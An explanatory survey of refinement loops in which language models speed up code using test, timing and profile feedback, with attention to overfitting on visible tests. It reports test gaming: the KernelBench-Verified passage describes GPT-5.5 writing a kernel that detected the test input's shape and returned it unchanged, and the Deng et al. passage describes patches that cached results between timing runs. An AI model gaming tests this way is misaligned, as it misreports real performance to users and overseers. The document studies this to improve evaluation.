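# Making code faster with test and profile feedback, and overfitting to the visible tests

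## The refinement loop and its two sets of tests

Program optimization means rewriting a program so that it does the same job in less time. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, do some of this automatically, but programmers still largely have to choose the algorithm themselves. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, give the example of two programs that print the sum of the numbers from 1 to N. One adds the numbers one at a time, which takes N steps, while the other computes N(N + 1)/2, which takes the same few steps whatever N is. Large language models can propose rewrites of this kind, but a single attempt often falls short. When Shypula and colleagues gave the GPT-4 of 2023 a plain instruction to speed up a program, 93% of its answers were correct, but only 8% were both correct and noticeably faster.

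The task comes in two forms. In one, the model receives a slow but correct program, called the reference program, and must return a faster one with the same outputs. In the other, it receives a problem statement in ordinary language and must write a fast program from scratch. Nobody can tell exactly how long a program will take just by reading it, and errors are easy to miss. Running the program shows how long it takes and whether its outputs are correct, at least for the inputs in the run, which is why the model is put in a loop.

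### One pass through the loop

In a refinement loop, a model writes a program, the surrounding software runs it, and the model revises the program using the results. Each pass is called a round. The visible tests are the ones whose results the loop is allowed to use, and each consists of an input and its expected output. At the end, the loop returns one program, usually the fastest that passed every visible test.

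*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) builds such a loop for large Python projects. The model gets a script that runs the slow code, and a profile showing where the program spends its time. It edits the code and submits a patch. A controller then rebuilds the project and runs whichever of the project's own tests the patch could affect. If the build or a test fails, the controller sends the model the error output. Otherwise, it times the script, profiles it again and sends back both results. The model may submit up to five patches, and the system keeps the fastest correct one, even if it was not the last.

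On one task, a text-replacement function in the numerical library NumPy, the five patches ran 1.40, 2.36, 5.56, 5.87 and 5.85 times as fast as the original. The jump at the third patch came after the profile showed that most of the remaining time went into creating a small object for every element of the array. No edit at the Python level could avoid this, so the model wrote a dedicated routine in C. The controller kept the fourth patch, which was the fastest. The model could read the script used to time the patches and choose among them.

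### Why some tests stay hidden

Visible tests tend to be few. *Search-Based LLMs for Code Optimization* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which used a loop on contest problems, had an average of 2.8 per problem. *RefineRL* (2026), also on contest programming, calls such tests "sparse and weak" and warns that a solution can pass them all and still fail on unseen cases. Researchers therefore keep a second set of tests out of the loop and use it only to judge the final output. Papers call these hidden, private or held-out tests. Gao and colleagues had an average of 95.9 per problem.

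Programming contests used visible and hidden tests before language models existed. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the problem statement gives contestants an example or two to debug against. The contest server then runs each submission on a long list of tests that contestants have not seen, and wrong submissions carry a penalty. Li and colleagues allowed AlphaCode ten submissions per problem, partly to stop a system from trying program after program on the hidden tests until something passed. A hidden test loses its value once someone uses its result to choose or repair a program, because it then serves as another visible test.

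Hidden tests are also finite and sometimes poor, so failures on them give only a lower bound on the number of wrong programs. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that a model had apparently solved in each of several collections and checked one accepted solution per problem by hand. In APPS, which has about 21 tests per problem, 60% of these solutions were wrong. In HumanEval, which has about 8, 30% were wrong. In their own collection, the share fell from 62% to 4% after they generated extra tests, bringing the average to about 204 per problem, and dropped problems with poor test coverage.

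### Speedup, pass@1 and "optimized"

Speedup is the running time of the original program divided by the running time of the new one, so 2 means half the time and 1 means no change. When Shypula and colleagues average speedup over many programs, they count any new program that is wrong or slower as 1, reasoning that the user can keep the original. This is fair only if the user notices the error. Under this rule, a method that doubles the speed of half its programs and breaks the other half still averages 1.5, so a speedup should be reported with a correctness figure.

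The average speedup also depends on how it is calculated. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026) reports both the speedup of each program and an overall speedup, which is the total old running time divided by the total new running time. If one program drops from 1 second to 0.1 and another stays at 100 seconds, the mean of the two speedups is 5.5, while the overall speedup is 1.01.

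Correctness is usually reported as pass@1, the share of problems for which a single output passes every test used for judging. It is the simplest case of pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the standard estimate of pass@k. For each problem, one generates n programs, counts the c that pass, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n all fail. With k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, so 50 passing programs out of 200 give 25%. For a refinement loop, the single output is the final program, however many the loop tried before it.

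A third measure combines the two. Shypula and colleagues count a program as optimized if it is correct and at least 10% faster than the original, and the 2026 work on mixed prompts keeps that threshold for comparison. The 10% isn't always calculated the same way. Shypula and colleagues divided the time saved by the old time when choosing their training pairs, which requires a speedup above 1.11. Gao and colleagues divide it by the new time, which requires 1.10. A program that goes from 1.00 to 0.905 seconds passes the second rule but fails the first.

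The margin allows for noisy timing, but it may be too small on ordinary hardware. Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs in which both programs were identical. The mean "speedup" was 1.12, which is past the threshold, and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91. They switched to gem5, a processor simulator that gives the same time on every run of a deterministic program. Other groups still use real machines and compensate for the noise. Gao and colleagues averaged 25 runs and left out the first, and Deng and colleagues report a separate count of patches that reach a speedup of at least 1.2.

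### A search that is fast and wrong

A small example adapted from *ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang, 2024) shows how a wrong program can pass tests. The reference program uses linear search to look for a number in a list. It checks the items from left to right and returns the position of the first match, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. On a million items, it may need a million comparisons.

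The model proposes binary search, which looks at the middle item of the list. If that item is smaller than the target, the search continues in the right half, and if it is larger, in the left half. Searching a million items now takes about 20 comparisons. The method relies on the list being in ascending order, since otherwise the target may be in the discarded half.

| List | Target | Linear search returns | Binary search returns |
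|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 1, 2] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the visible test is the first row, the two programs agree and the new one passes. On [3, 1, 2] with target 3, binary search finds 1 in the middle, moves right, finds 2, moves right again and runs out of list. It returns −1 although the target is in position 0. A visible test on an unsorted list could still miss this fault, because binary search gives the right answer for the other two targets in [3, 1, 2]. The last row shows a subtler difference. On a sorted list with repeats, linear search returns the first match and binary search returns whichever match it lands on. This is an error if the new program must reproduce the reference program's outputs, but not if the problem statement asks for any matching position.

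Once the wrong program passes the visible tests, the feedback in later rounds contains nothing that would lead the model to repair it. Every test passes, and the program runs far faster on a long sorted list. It would also pass ten more visible tests that used sorted lists of distinct numbers.

### Four outcomes that look alike in a summary table

Binary search on the unsorted list is a false pass, which is a program that passes all visible tests but fails at least one hidden test. Papers often report false passes together with three other outcomes that have different causes.

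| Outcome | On the visible tests | On the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | At least one wrong output | No further evidence needed |
| False pass | All outputs right | At least one wrong output |
| Narrow speedup | Right and fast | Right, but with little or no gain |
| Tampering with the measurement | The recorded result or time is not a true record of the program's work | Depends on whether the same trick works there |

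In an ordinary failure, the loop keeps a bad edit that it could have rejected. Waghjale and colleagues call a rewrite that runs faster but fails all the tests a "spurious optimization". Such programs lower pass@1 just as false passes do, so a fall in pass@1 over several rounds is not enough to show overfitting. The loop may be returning its latest revision without checking it.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false pass under pressure for speed. The task was to write a kernel, a small program that does arithmetic on a graphics processor, for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test draws all its inputs between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the test input by its shape and returned it unchanged, which is the right answer whenever nothing is negative. The kernel passed,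 with a recorded speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that flip the sign of the inputs, and this kind of shortcut fails them.

A narrow speedup produces no wrong output. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark of optimization tasks in real code repositories, describes patches that hard-code the array shapes or data types of the timing script and would lose their gains after minor changes to the input. Finding these patches requires hidden timing runs, which many benchmarks lack. Deng and colleagues tested their loop on GSO, which times each patch on hidden workloads, and on a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency, which times it only on the script the model already has. Researchers also disagree about which speedups are too narrow and which are good engineering. Zhang and colleagues change the values of their hidden inputs but not the shapes, because they regard a kernel built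 for one shape as legitimate. SWE-fficiency, however, lists expected shapes among the things a patch should not hard-code. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, argue that the answer depends on the purpose, and that a program that will only ever run one workload can reasonably be specialized to it.

Tampering changes a program's recorded speed without changing its real speed. In one experiment by Deng and colleagues, the model received only timings between rounds, and the timing script ran the same workload many times. A detector flagged 18 high-scoring patches, and 14 of them kept state or results between runs so that only the first run did the work. When the researchers timed only the first run and repeated the experiment, the number flagged fell to 3. A patch that reuses state or results this way can still give correct answers on every input, in which case hidden correctness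 tests will not expose it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies the ways coding agents game their rewards, and it likewise separates interfering with the test software and changing the tests or expected outputs from overfitting to visible tests.

### When iteration is to blame

Zhang and colleagues drew five independent answers per problem and gave the model no feedback between them, so the ReLU kernel did not come from a refinement loop. Weak tests let wrong programs through with or without such a loop, so false passes at the end of one may show only how weak its tests were.

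The false-pass rate is the number of false passes divided by the number of programs that pass the visible tests. From here on, a result counts as evidence that iteration causes overfitting only if this rate rises with the number of rounds on the same problems, or if it exceeds the rate among independent samples given an equal budget and the same selection on the visible tests. Suppose 40 programs pass the visible tests after the first round, 8 of them falsely, and 60 pass after the fifth. If 12 of the 60 are false passes, the rate is still 20%, so the increase in false passes is not evidence that iteration causes overfitting. If 18 are, the rate has risen to 30%, and that rise needs explaining.

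Problems solved only in the fifth round are probably harder than those solved in the first, and their solutions may be wrong more often for that reason alone. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) started from 220 code patches that had failed their visible tests. After refinement, 22 of them passed, but 14 of those 22 failed the hidden tests. That is a false-pass rate of 64%, but the sample included only problems where the first attempt had failed. Separating the effect of the loop from the difficulty of the problems would require fresh attempts at the same 220 problems with the same budget.

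Published comparisons seldom fit the criterion exactly. Gao and colleagues saw their C++ results peak at the fourth iteration and suggested overfitting to the public tests as the reason, but a falling score does not count false passes. Deng and colleagues compared their loop with five independent runs of another agent, but they picked the best of the five by its hidden-test results, which removes false passes from the independent runs whenever at least one run is correct. The five runs also cost $11.01 per task on GSO, against $2.88 for the loop. The comparison is useful for judging speed and cost but shows little about overfitting. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it records the visible and hidden pass rates at every step of the search. However, it measures the difference between the two rates over tests, not programs, so a program that passes every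 visible test and 95 of 100 hidden ones adds only 5 points to the difference, even though it is a false pass.

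## What the model is told: profiles, timings, slow tests and written criticism

Between rounds, the model's weights stay the same and only its prompt changes, so any feedback on its last program must be text. This can be the model's own criticism of the code, a running time, a profile, a slow test, or a second program for comparison. A running time reveals almost nothing about the visible tests, but a test copied into the prompt gives the model an exact input and its expected output.

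### Written criticism without running the code

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a program, criticized it and rewrote it without running it. The prompt for the criticism included examples that named a specific flaw and remedy. In one example, the criticism was that a loop adding the numbers from 1 to N is brute force and a formula would be better. The process ran for up to four rounds, with all the earlier programs and criticisms in the prompt, and the last revision became the output.

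This raised the share of programs that GPT-4 optimized from 27.3% to 36.0%, and the share for ChatGPT from 23.9% to 27.5%. In a further experiment, ChatGPT reached 24.8% when asked to revise its code without any criticism, and 26.0% with generic criticism such as "improve the efficiency of the code". Specific criticism therefore accounts for only the last 1.5 points of ChatGPT's 3.6-point gain. Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the average share across three models rose from 22.0% to 27.0%. It then rose to 27.9% and 28.8% in the next two rounds.

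Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed cases from code optimization and mathematics problems and traced most of them to bad criticism. The model had proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of the cases and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. Only 6% failed because the model applied good advice badly. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT found nothing wrong in 94% of cases and its score barely moved, but the gain grew to more than 5% when it received outside feedback on whether its answer was wrong. For code, running the program can provide that feedback.

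The problem persists with newer models. *EFFIPAIR* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026) reran the 2024 self-criticism loop of Waghjale and colleagues with GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash on three benchmarks. In all nine combinations, self-criticism gave a lower efficiency score than having the model write the code directly, and in eight it also gave a lower pass@1. The worst case for GPT-5 mini was ENAMEL, a benchmark that compares programs with expert solutions on demanding inputs, where pass@1 was 73.2% with self-criticism and 92.3% without. These results come from single runs and conflict with the original experiments, where written feedback gave the largest speedups and execution results gave the best correctness.

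### Time and memory, line by line

*EFFI-LEARNER* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the model measurements of its own code. Its loop runs the program on the visible tests with two profilers, one for the time spent on each line and one for memory use. The next prompt contains the task, a test case, the current code, both profiles and instructions for optimizing. The loop then checks the revision on the visible tests and runs for up to five rounds.

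In one of their examples, the program must find the only number that appears once in a list where every other number appears twice. For each number, the model's first program counted how often it appeared in the whole list. The profile showed that the counting line took 30,861 of the program's 31,233 microseconds. The model then wrote a program that goes through the list once, combining the numbers using exclusive or, an operation in which two equal numbers cancel out. The new program took 113 microseconds. The profile located the slow line, but the model had to know about exclusive or already.

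Huang and colleagues tested 22 models on EffiBench, a collection of LeetCode problems with efficient human solutions. The mean running time fell for every model, by 87.1% for one and by 2.9% to 22.2% for the others. The median reduction was about 10%.

They also changed the feedback while keeping the model and the problems the same. The table gives the mean running time in seconds.

| Feedback | CodeLlama-70B | GPT-3.5 |
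|---|---|---|
| First program, no revision | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Only a request for more efficient code | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Total time and memory use | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Memory profile | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Time profile | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Both profiles | 0.47 | 0.28 |

For CodeLlama-70B, the request alone raised the running time by 51.9%, while the request with both profiles cut it by 9.6%. Most of that difference comes from avoiding slowdowns. A loop that went back to the first program whenever a revision was slower would have prevented the average increase on the same problems without any profile.

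The results for GPT-3.5 are less favorable to profiles. The two totals alone brought its code's running time down to 0.30 seconds, less than with either profile by itself. The profiles helped more with memory. Huang and colleagues measure total memory use by adding up the memory a program holds over its whole run. Total memory use fell by 92% with both profiles, but rose by 24% with the totals alone and nearly doubled with the bare request.

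Further rounds brought smaller improvements. CodeLlama-70B went from 0.52 to 0.48 seconds in the first round, reached 0.47 in the third and stayed there. GPT-3.5 kept improving for longer, going from 0.36 seconds to 0.33, 0.31, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.28 over five rounds. Huang and colleagues conclude that the first round brings the largest improvement. That holds for memory, but measured against the human solutions, GPT-3.5 saved slightly more time in its second round than in its first.

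### Four programs behind an 87% improvement

These averages cover only problems where both the first program and the optimized one pass every hidden test. This makes sense for measuring speed, since the running time of a wrong program means little. But if the loop breaks a working program, that problem is left out of the average, and a weak model's average may cover very few problems.

The 87.1% improvement is for StarCoder2-15B, whose pass@1 after optimization was 0.4%. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) confirms that EffiBench has 1,000 problems, so the figure is based on about four programs. The programs' mean time fell from 0.93 to 0.12 seconds, a total saving of about 3.2 seconds, and one very slow first attempt could account for nearly all of it.

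Emami and colleagues reran the five-round loop with 11 newer open models, after repairing the tests of 122 problems, some of which had wrong expected outputs. Ten models cut the running time of their programs by between 1.1% and 12.6%, and the eleventh cut it by 29.0%. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 81% of the problems and cut running time by an average of 1.5% across about 800 programs. Its first programs already ran about as fast as the human solutions, which left little room for improvement. Small exercises are probably no longer a good way to measure how much a profile helps models of this quality.

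### Profiles in large projects

In a large project, the slow code may be several layers below the function someone wants to speed up, often in another language. Deng and colleagues compared kinds of feedback for GPT-5.1 in this setting. In the table, a patch matches the expert if it is correct and achieves at least 95% of the speedup of a human expert's patch. The figures for matching the expert exclude patches that a detector flagged for tampering with the measurement.

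| Feedback after each patch | GSO: correct | GSO: matches expert | SWE-fficiency sample: correct | SWE-fficiency sample: matches expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 91.2% | 29.4% | 80% | 46% |
| Timing and test failures | 96.1% | 20.6% | 93% | 46% |
| Timing and profile | 95.1% | 34.4% | 83% | 57% |
| All three | 96.1% | 39.2% | 90% | 74% |

On GSO, where hidden tests decide correctness, showing the model test failures as well as timings led to correct patches on five more of the 102 tasks than timings alone. But fewer patches matched the expert. The model may have turned to safer edits, since the share of patches at least 1.2 times as fast as the original also fell, from 67.6% to 47.1%. Adding the profile more than reversed the loss. With both the profile and the test failures, the model had a reason to attempt difficult changes and could find out when it had broken something.

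The profile helped most where the bottleneck was hard to see from the Python code. Adding the profile to the timing raised the share of matching patches from 18.3% to 25.0% on GSO tasks where the human expert had changed compiled code, and from 45.2% to 47.6% on tasks that needed only Python changes. Python's built-in profiler, cProfile, records only Python functions, so Deng and colleagues used one that also covers compiled code. It samples the active functions 100 times a second for ten seconds. The software discards setup time and groups the rest by function, and a separate model call writes a short summary of the result.

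That preparation seems to matter. An agent that received only instructions for running the profiler itself matched the expert on 16.7% of GSO tasks, compared with 39.2% for the full system, although other parts of the workflow may explain some of the gap. The open model Kimi-K2 improved only from 3.9% with a standard agent to 5.9% with the full system. Deng and colleagues found that open models had trouble picking out the relevant information and making the changes it suggested.

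Graphics-processor kernels also improved when the model received both error reports and profiles. In *KernelBench* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 produced kernels that were correct and ran faster than the standard PyTorch code for 36% of the problems at the second difficulty level. Ten rounds with both kinds of feedback raised this to 72%. The error reports were especially useful for repairing kernels that crashed or would not run, so part of the increase came from getting more kernels to work.

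### The slowest test

A profile can be long, and it describes the program more than the inputs that make it slow. *PerfCodeGen* (Peng, Gotmare and colleagues, 2024) instead showed the model the test on which its program took longest.

Their system works in two stages. In the first, the model writes one or more programs, and any program that fails a test gets one attempt at repair, with the failed test in the prompt. In the second stage, the model revises each correct program for speed. If the revision still passes, the system runs it 12 times on every test. For each test it sorts the times from shortest to longest, drops the first and the last, and averages the rest. With E runs and sorted times t(1) to t(E), the estimate is

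t̂ = [t(2) + t(3) + … + t(E − 1)] / (E − 2)

Suppose ten runs of a test take 10 milliseconds each, one takes 9, and one takes 40 because the computer was busy. The ordinary mean is 12.4 milliseconds, while the trimmed mean, which leaves out the fastest and slowest runs, is 10. Trimming removes only one slow run per test, so if two runs take 40 milliseconds, one of them stays in the average.

The system then puts the test with the largest t̂ into the prompt for one more revision. If no revision passes all the tests, it returns the fastest correct program from the first stage. A correct revision replaces the earlier program even if the revision is slower. Peng and colleagues chose not to compare the two times, to make the evaluation stricter.

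The table compares this feedback with other ways of asking GPT-3.5 for faster code. It shows the share of problems for which the resulting code was correct and at least 10% faster than the benchmark's own solution.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| First program, no revision | 16.05% | 44.10% |
| Request for faster code | 19.14% | 44.10% |
| Request with three worked examples | 19.14% | 44.98% |
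| Request with a list of common optimizations | 16.67% | 32.75% |
| Plan first, then revise | 19.14% | 45.85% |
| Analyze the time complexity, then revise | 18.52% | 46.29% |
| One model writes, another reviews | 18.52% | 41.48% |
| Leader, programmer and reviewer | 20.37% | 42.79% |
| Report whether the revision was faster | 21.60% | 42.79% |
| Show the slowest test | 22.22% | 47.16% |

Showing the slowest test gave the best results on both benchmarks, but by small margins. The percentages correspond to 162 problems on HumanEval and 229 on MBPP. On HumanEval, showing the slowest test produced one more fast program than reporting whether the revision had helped. On MBPP, it produced two more than asking for a time-complexity analysis. The first row is a poor baseline because it leaves out the repair stage that all the other methods include. Compared with a plain request for faster code, showing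 the slowest test produced five more fast programs on HumanEval and seven more on MBPP.

The advantage of complexity analysis may not last over several rounds. *Improving Code Efficiency with Iterative Refinement using LLMs* describes a loop that returns running time, memory use and errors to the model. It reports that asking the model to predict its code's complexity made later rounds worse. The models were poor at naming a program's complexity but good at rewriting slow programs into fast ones.

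Overfitting can't be detected from these figures, because Peng and colleagues kept no tests hidden. They describe their goal as the fastest program "given all unit tests for a task", and they note that their correctness figures are not comparable with those of methods that use the tests only for judging. They use the same tests to repair the program, to find the slow input and to judge whether the result is correct. A program that recognized the slow input and returned a stored answer would count as both correct and fast. This is a real risk, because Li and colleagues found that wrong programs can pass HumanEval's tests. Additional tests would make it easy to measure whether models write such programs more often when shown the slowest test than when shown a profile.

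### Two similar programs, one slower

A running time, a profile and a slow test each describe a single program, without showing the model a faster one. Hajizadeh and Jana show the model two of its own programs that have a similar structure but run at different speeds, so that comparing them suggests what to change.

The model first writes three programs for the task. The system pairs the fastest correct one with the slowest other correct program whose structural similarity to it is at least 0.85. To measure similarity, it counts how often each of 132 kinds of syntax element occurs in each program and computes the cosine similarity of the counts, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. The next prompt contains both programs and a short profile summary, with the function's own share of the running time and up to five of its most time-consuming calls. Hajizadeh and Jana leave the benchmark's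 tests out of the prompt to reduce overfitting. The system adds the new program to the others and selects a pair again for a second round.

In one example, the two programs filled in the same table of intermediate results and differed only in how they stored it. The faster one took 900 milliseconds. After two rounds the model had replaced the table with six ordinary variables, and the program took 100 milliseconds.

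The method had the highest efficiency score in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, ahead of the loops of Huang and colleagues and of Waghjale and colleagues. Most of the improvement came before any feedback. Hajizadeh and Jana found that the fastest correct program among the first three already achieved between 61% and 95% of the total gain over a single plain request, depending on the combination. The two rounds of refinement added between 0.3 and 6.4 points.

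A second experiment on ENAMEL separates the effect of execution feedback from the effect of pairing. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash scored 75.1 when refining one program without execution feedback, 79.1 with the feedback, and 80.3 with the full method, which uses a matched pair. Across the four models in this experiment, execution feedback on a single program added between 2.2 and 5.2 points, and the matched pair added another 0.2 to 1.2. The gain from pairing is about as large as the variation the table reports for each method, so the evidence that pairing helps is weak.

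Correctness held up, though of the three benchmarks only EvalPerf is a strong check of this. On EvalPerf, the loop used about 4 inputs per task to select programs, and the final evaluation used 285. Over the two rounds, pass@1 rose for two models and stayed the same for the third. On ENAMEL, the loop used 16 of the 20 test cases that decided the score, and on Mercury it used the benchmark's own test cases.

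The gain disappeared in large projects. On 125 tasks from SWE-Perf, a benchmark built from real performance improvements, the best patch without refinement made the code 1.21% faster on average, compared with 1.19% after refinement with a profile and 1.24% with a matched pair. Deng and colleagues found that profiles had a large effect, and differences between the two setups may explain the discrepancy. In SWE-Perf, the model received the names of the functions that the expert had changed, so a profile could add less information. Deng's agent had to find the bottleneck itself, and it could explore the project and submit up to five patches.

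### Feedback or prior knowledge

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that what a model learned in training matters more than the feedback it collects during the loop. The paper writes the next proposal as q(θ, c), where θ is the model's weights and c is everything in its prompt. Feedback changes c but not θ, which determines how the model responds to c. A classical search method, by contrast, starts with no knowledge of the task and updates its own parameters after each result.

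One experiment varied the models' familiarity with the task by having them write the same computations in CUDA, the usual language for Nvidia's graphics processors, and in TVM IR, a compiler's internal language that is much rarer in public code. After each attempt, the model received advice on speeding up a correct kernel or repairing a faulty one. On the second-level problems with small inputs, the share of correct kernels from gpt-oss-120b rose from 33% to 44% between the first and fifth rounds in CUDA. It fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR, even though the model had started from a working program in that language.

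Despite the fall, feedback improved some kernels in TVM IR. Redko and colleagues counted the kernels that had improved on their first version and found larger relative gains there than in CUDA. But the loop also broke other kernels. A rule that kept the best correct version would have saved the improvements, and it would have mattered more in TVM IR, the less familiar language.

Their stronger evidence is that the models did not use information they had. Redko and colleagues asked for CUDA kernels for ten input sizes and, in half the prompts, told the model to pay attention to the size. This made no measurable difference. For matrix multiplication, up to 78% of the kernels used one of the same three settings of the parameters that control hardware performance, whatever the input size, and the models' usual settings were up to 1.76 times slower than the best ones. MetaSchedule, a conventional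 search tool that measures variants on the hardware, did about as well as the models in TVM IR at the benchmark's standard sizes. At unusually small sizes, it beat the models on 65% to 71% of the kernels.

Knowledge also explains much of the improvement on ordinary programs. In Hajizadeh and Jana's ENAMEL experiment, the four models scored between 55 and 61 with a single draft written by always choosing the most likely next token, and between 63 and 79 with a single randomly sampled draft. Neither draft was run before scoring, yet for each model the difference between them was larger than the gain from execution feedback.

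Still, feedback does help when the model stays the same, as Huang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues found in their experiments. Redko and colleagues themselves found that a series of revisions with feedback usually beat a batch of independent attempts with the same budget. But their experiments vary how familiar the task is without removing the feedback, so they don't show how much each contributes to the result. CUDA and TVM IR also differ in how the task is set up, and the models' training data is unknown, so Redko and colleagues do not claim that familiarity alone caused the difference. Most plausibly, feedback helps a model choose among changes it has already learned to make. Feedback can identify the line that repeatedly counts the same numbers, but a model that has never learned about exclusive or (XOR) will have to find another way to speed that line up.

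## Searching over candidates and deciding which to keep

If feedback mostly helps a model choose among changes it has already learned to make, a loop can also gain by trying several of them and keeping the best. Simple loops don't do this. In Huang and colleagues' loop, each revision that passes the visible tests replaces the previous program, even if it is slower, and the next round starts from there. One slow rewrite can therefore undo the progress of earlier rounds. Hajizadeh and Jana checked how often this happens by running their own loop with and without a pool of earlier programs. Without the pool, running time rose from one round to the next several times.

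*Afterburner* (2025), a system for making code more efficient, avoids this by always continuing from the best-performing program. But a single line of revisions can still lose good ideas. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a slow program divides ten million multiples of a number A by B and records the remainders. One rewrite stops after B multiples, because the remainders then repeat. Another keeps the limit of ten million but stops as soon as it finds the target remainder. Keeping only the faster rewrite would lose the other improvement. Their system, SBLLM, kept both, and in the next round the model wrote a program that combined them.

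### How SBLLM chooses what goes into the prompt

SBLLM starts with several rewrites from ordinary prompting and runs them on the visible tests. It sorts them by speedup and works down the list, keeping each program that passes every test unless it has already kept one with the same structure. To compare structures, it parses each program into a syntax tree and replaces names, numbers and strings with placeholders. Two programs that differ only in a constant, such as an array size, therefore count as duplicates, and SBLLM keeps the faster one even if its array is too small for larger inputs.

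SBLLM puts the top three programs into the next prompt. If fewer than three distinct programs are correct, it adds failed ones to reach three, since they may help the model avoid the same errors. It picks the failed programs that take the fewest edits to turn into the other failed programs, which favors common mistakes over unusual ones.

The prompt also includes two edits from other programs. SBLLM draws on a collection of slow programs paired with faster versions by the same programmer, with 36,857 pairs in Python and 77,967 in C++. It scores each pair using BM25, a standard measure of how well two texts match. Let I be the match between the stored slow program and the program to optimize. For each selected candidate r, let O(r) be the match between the stored edit and the edit that produced r, averaged over the deleted and added lines. SBLLM takes the pair with the highest score on each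 of these measures:

similar = I + Σ O(r)

different = I + Σ [max O(r) − O(r)]

Here max O(r) is the best match that any stored edit has with candidate r. Both measures favor slow programs that resemble the current one. The first also favors changes similar to those the model has tried, while the second favors changes that differ from them.

Retrieving a similar edit can help repair a good idea. One candidate for finding prime numbers created an empty list and then wrote to positions that did not exist, and the retrieved edit showed the list created at full length. A different edit can suggest a new approach, as when a candidate was still removing characters from a string one at a time and the retrieved edit extracted the needed part in a single call.

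The prompt then asks the model to analyze the optimizations in the existing versions, look for opportunities that none of them has used, and write a new program. Gao and colleagues compare the first two steps to crossover and mutation, which evolutionary algorithms use to combine and alter candidates. SBLLM leaves the combining to the model. It then adds the new programs to the three selected ones and repeats the selection. The search ends after four rounds, or earlier if the selection stays the same and includes a successful optimization. SBLLM then uses the same ranking on the visible tests to choose the output.

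The paper's example of mutation appears to contain the kind of error these tests can miss. The original program reads a list of contest submissions and looks at every wrong attempt made before a problem was solved. The rewrite records only whether a problem has had a wrong attempt. Part of the code is left out, but as printed, the rewrite would count two wrong attempts on the same problem as one, while the original seems to count both. Visible tests with at most one wrong attempt per problem would not reveal the difference.

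### Much of SBLLM's gain comes from selection

Gao and colleagues report that SBLLM improves efficiency "by up to 209.59%". On their scale, 100 means no change, so this is a speedup of about 2.1, not 3.1. The figure is for GPT-4 on a 10% sample of 986 Python programs and allows five outputs per program. With only the top-ranked output, the average speedup was 2.02, compared with 1.73 for the best of the simpler prompts. For C++ programs, which the compiler had already optimized heavily, the corresponding figures were 1.43 and 1.33.

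The table shows how ChatGPT's top-ranked output changed when parts of the system were removed. "Optimized" again means correct and at least 10% faster.

| Version | Python: optimized | Python: speedup | C++: optimized | C++: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt, no search | 27.89% | 1.48 | 3.08% | 1.06 |
| Full SBLLM | 34.58% | 1.75 | 5.93% | 1.21 |
| Selection by speedup alone | 23.65% | 1.56 | 3.88% | 1.11 |
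| No similar edit | 32.49% | 1.66 | 4.57% | 1.17 |
| No different edit | 36.04% | 1.77 | 5.36% | 1.15 |
| No crossover and mutation instructions | 34.11% | 1.70 | 4.90% | 1.13 |
| None of these components | 25.38% | 1.53 | 3.64% | 1.12 |

The selection rule matters most. When SBLLM selected by speedup alone, it optimized fewer Python programs than a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to explain its plan before writing the code. Search with none of SBLLM's components also optimized fewer, though its average speedup was slightly higher than the prompt's. Gao and colleagues conclude that every component contributes, but the Python results were slightly better without the different edit.

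Selection also complicates the comparison between SBLLM and simpler prompts. SBLLM ranks its outputs by running them on the visible tests, while the simpler methods rank theirs by the probability the model gave them. If all five outputs count, SBLLM optimizes 38.44% of the Python programs with ChatGPT, and the chain-of-thought prompt optimizes 38.34%. Most of SBLLM's lead on the top-ranked output therefore seems to come from better ranking of the five. The search also found faster programs, with an average speedup of 1.82 against 1.65 over five outputs. With Gemini, SBLLM still optimized a clearly larger share of programs, at 28.40% against 20.69%.

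### Scoring a search by its best program

At the end of a search, only the fastest correct program matters. Reinforcement learning, which trains or guides a system by rewards, normally adds up the rewards along the way. Suppose one series of revisions has speedups of 1.0, 1.0 and 3.0, and another has 1.8 three times. The second has the larger sum, but the first contains the better program. Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *MaxCode*, therefore score a search by its highest reward. The value of a state s, when the best reward so far is u, is

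V(s, u) = E[max(u, G)]

where G is the best reward in the rest of the search and E is the expected value.

MaxCode changes the prompt of the model that writes the code, without training the model further. The prompt can include the whole history of attempts and the best program so far with its results. A second call to the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turns the raw test and timing results into a written diagnosis with suggestions.

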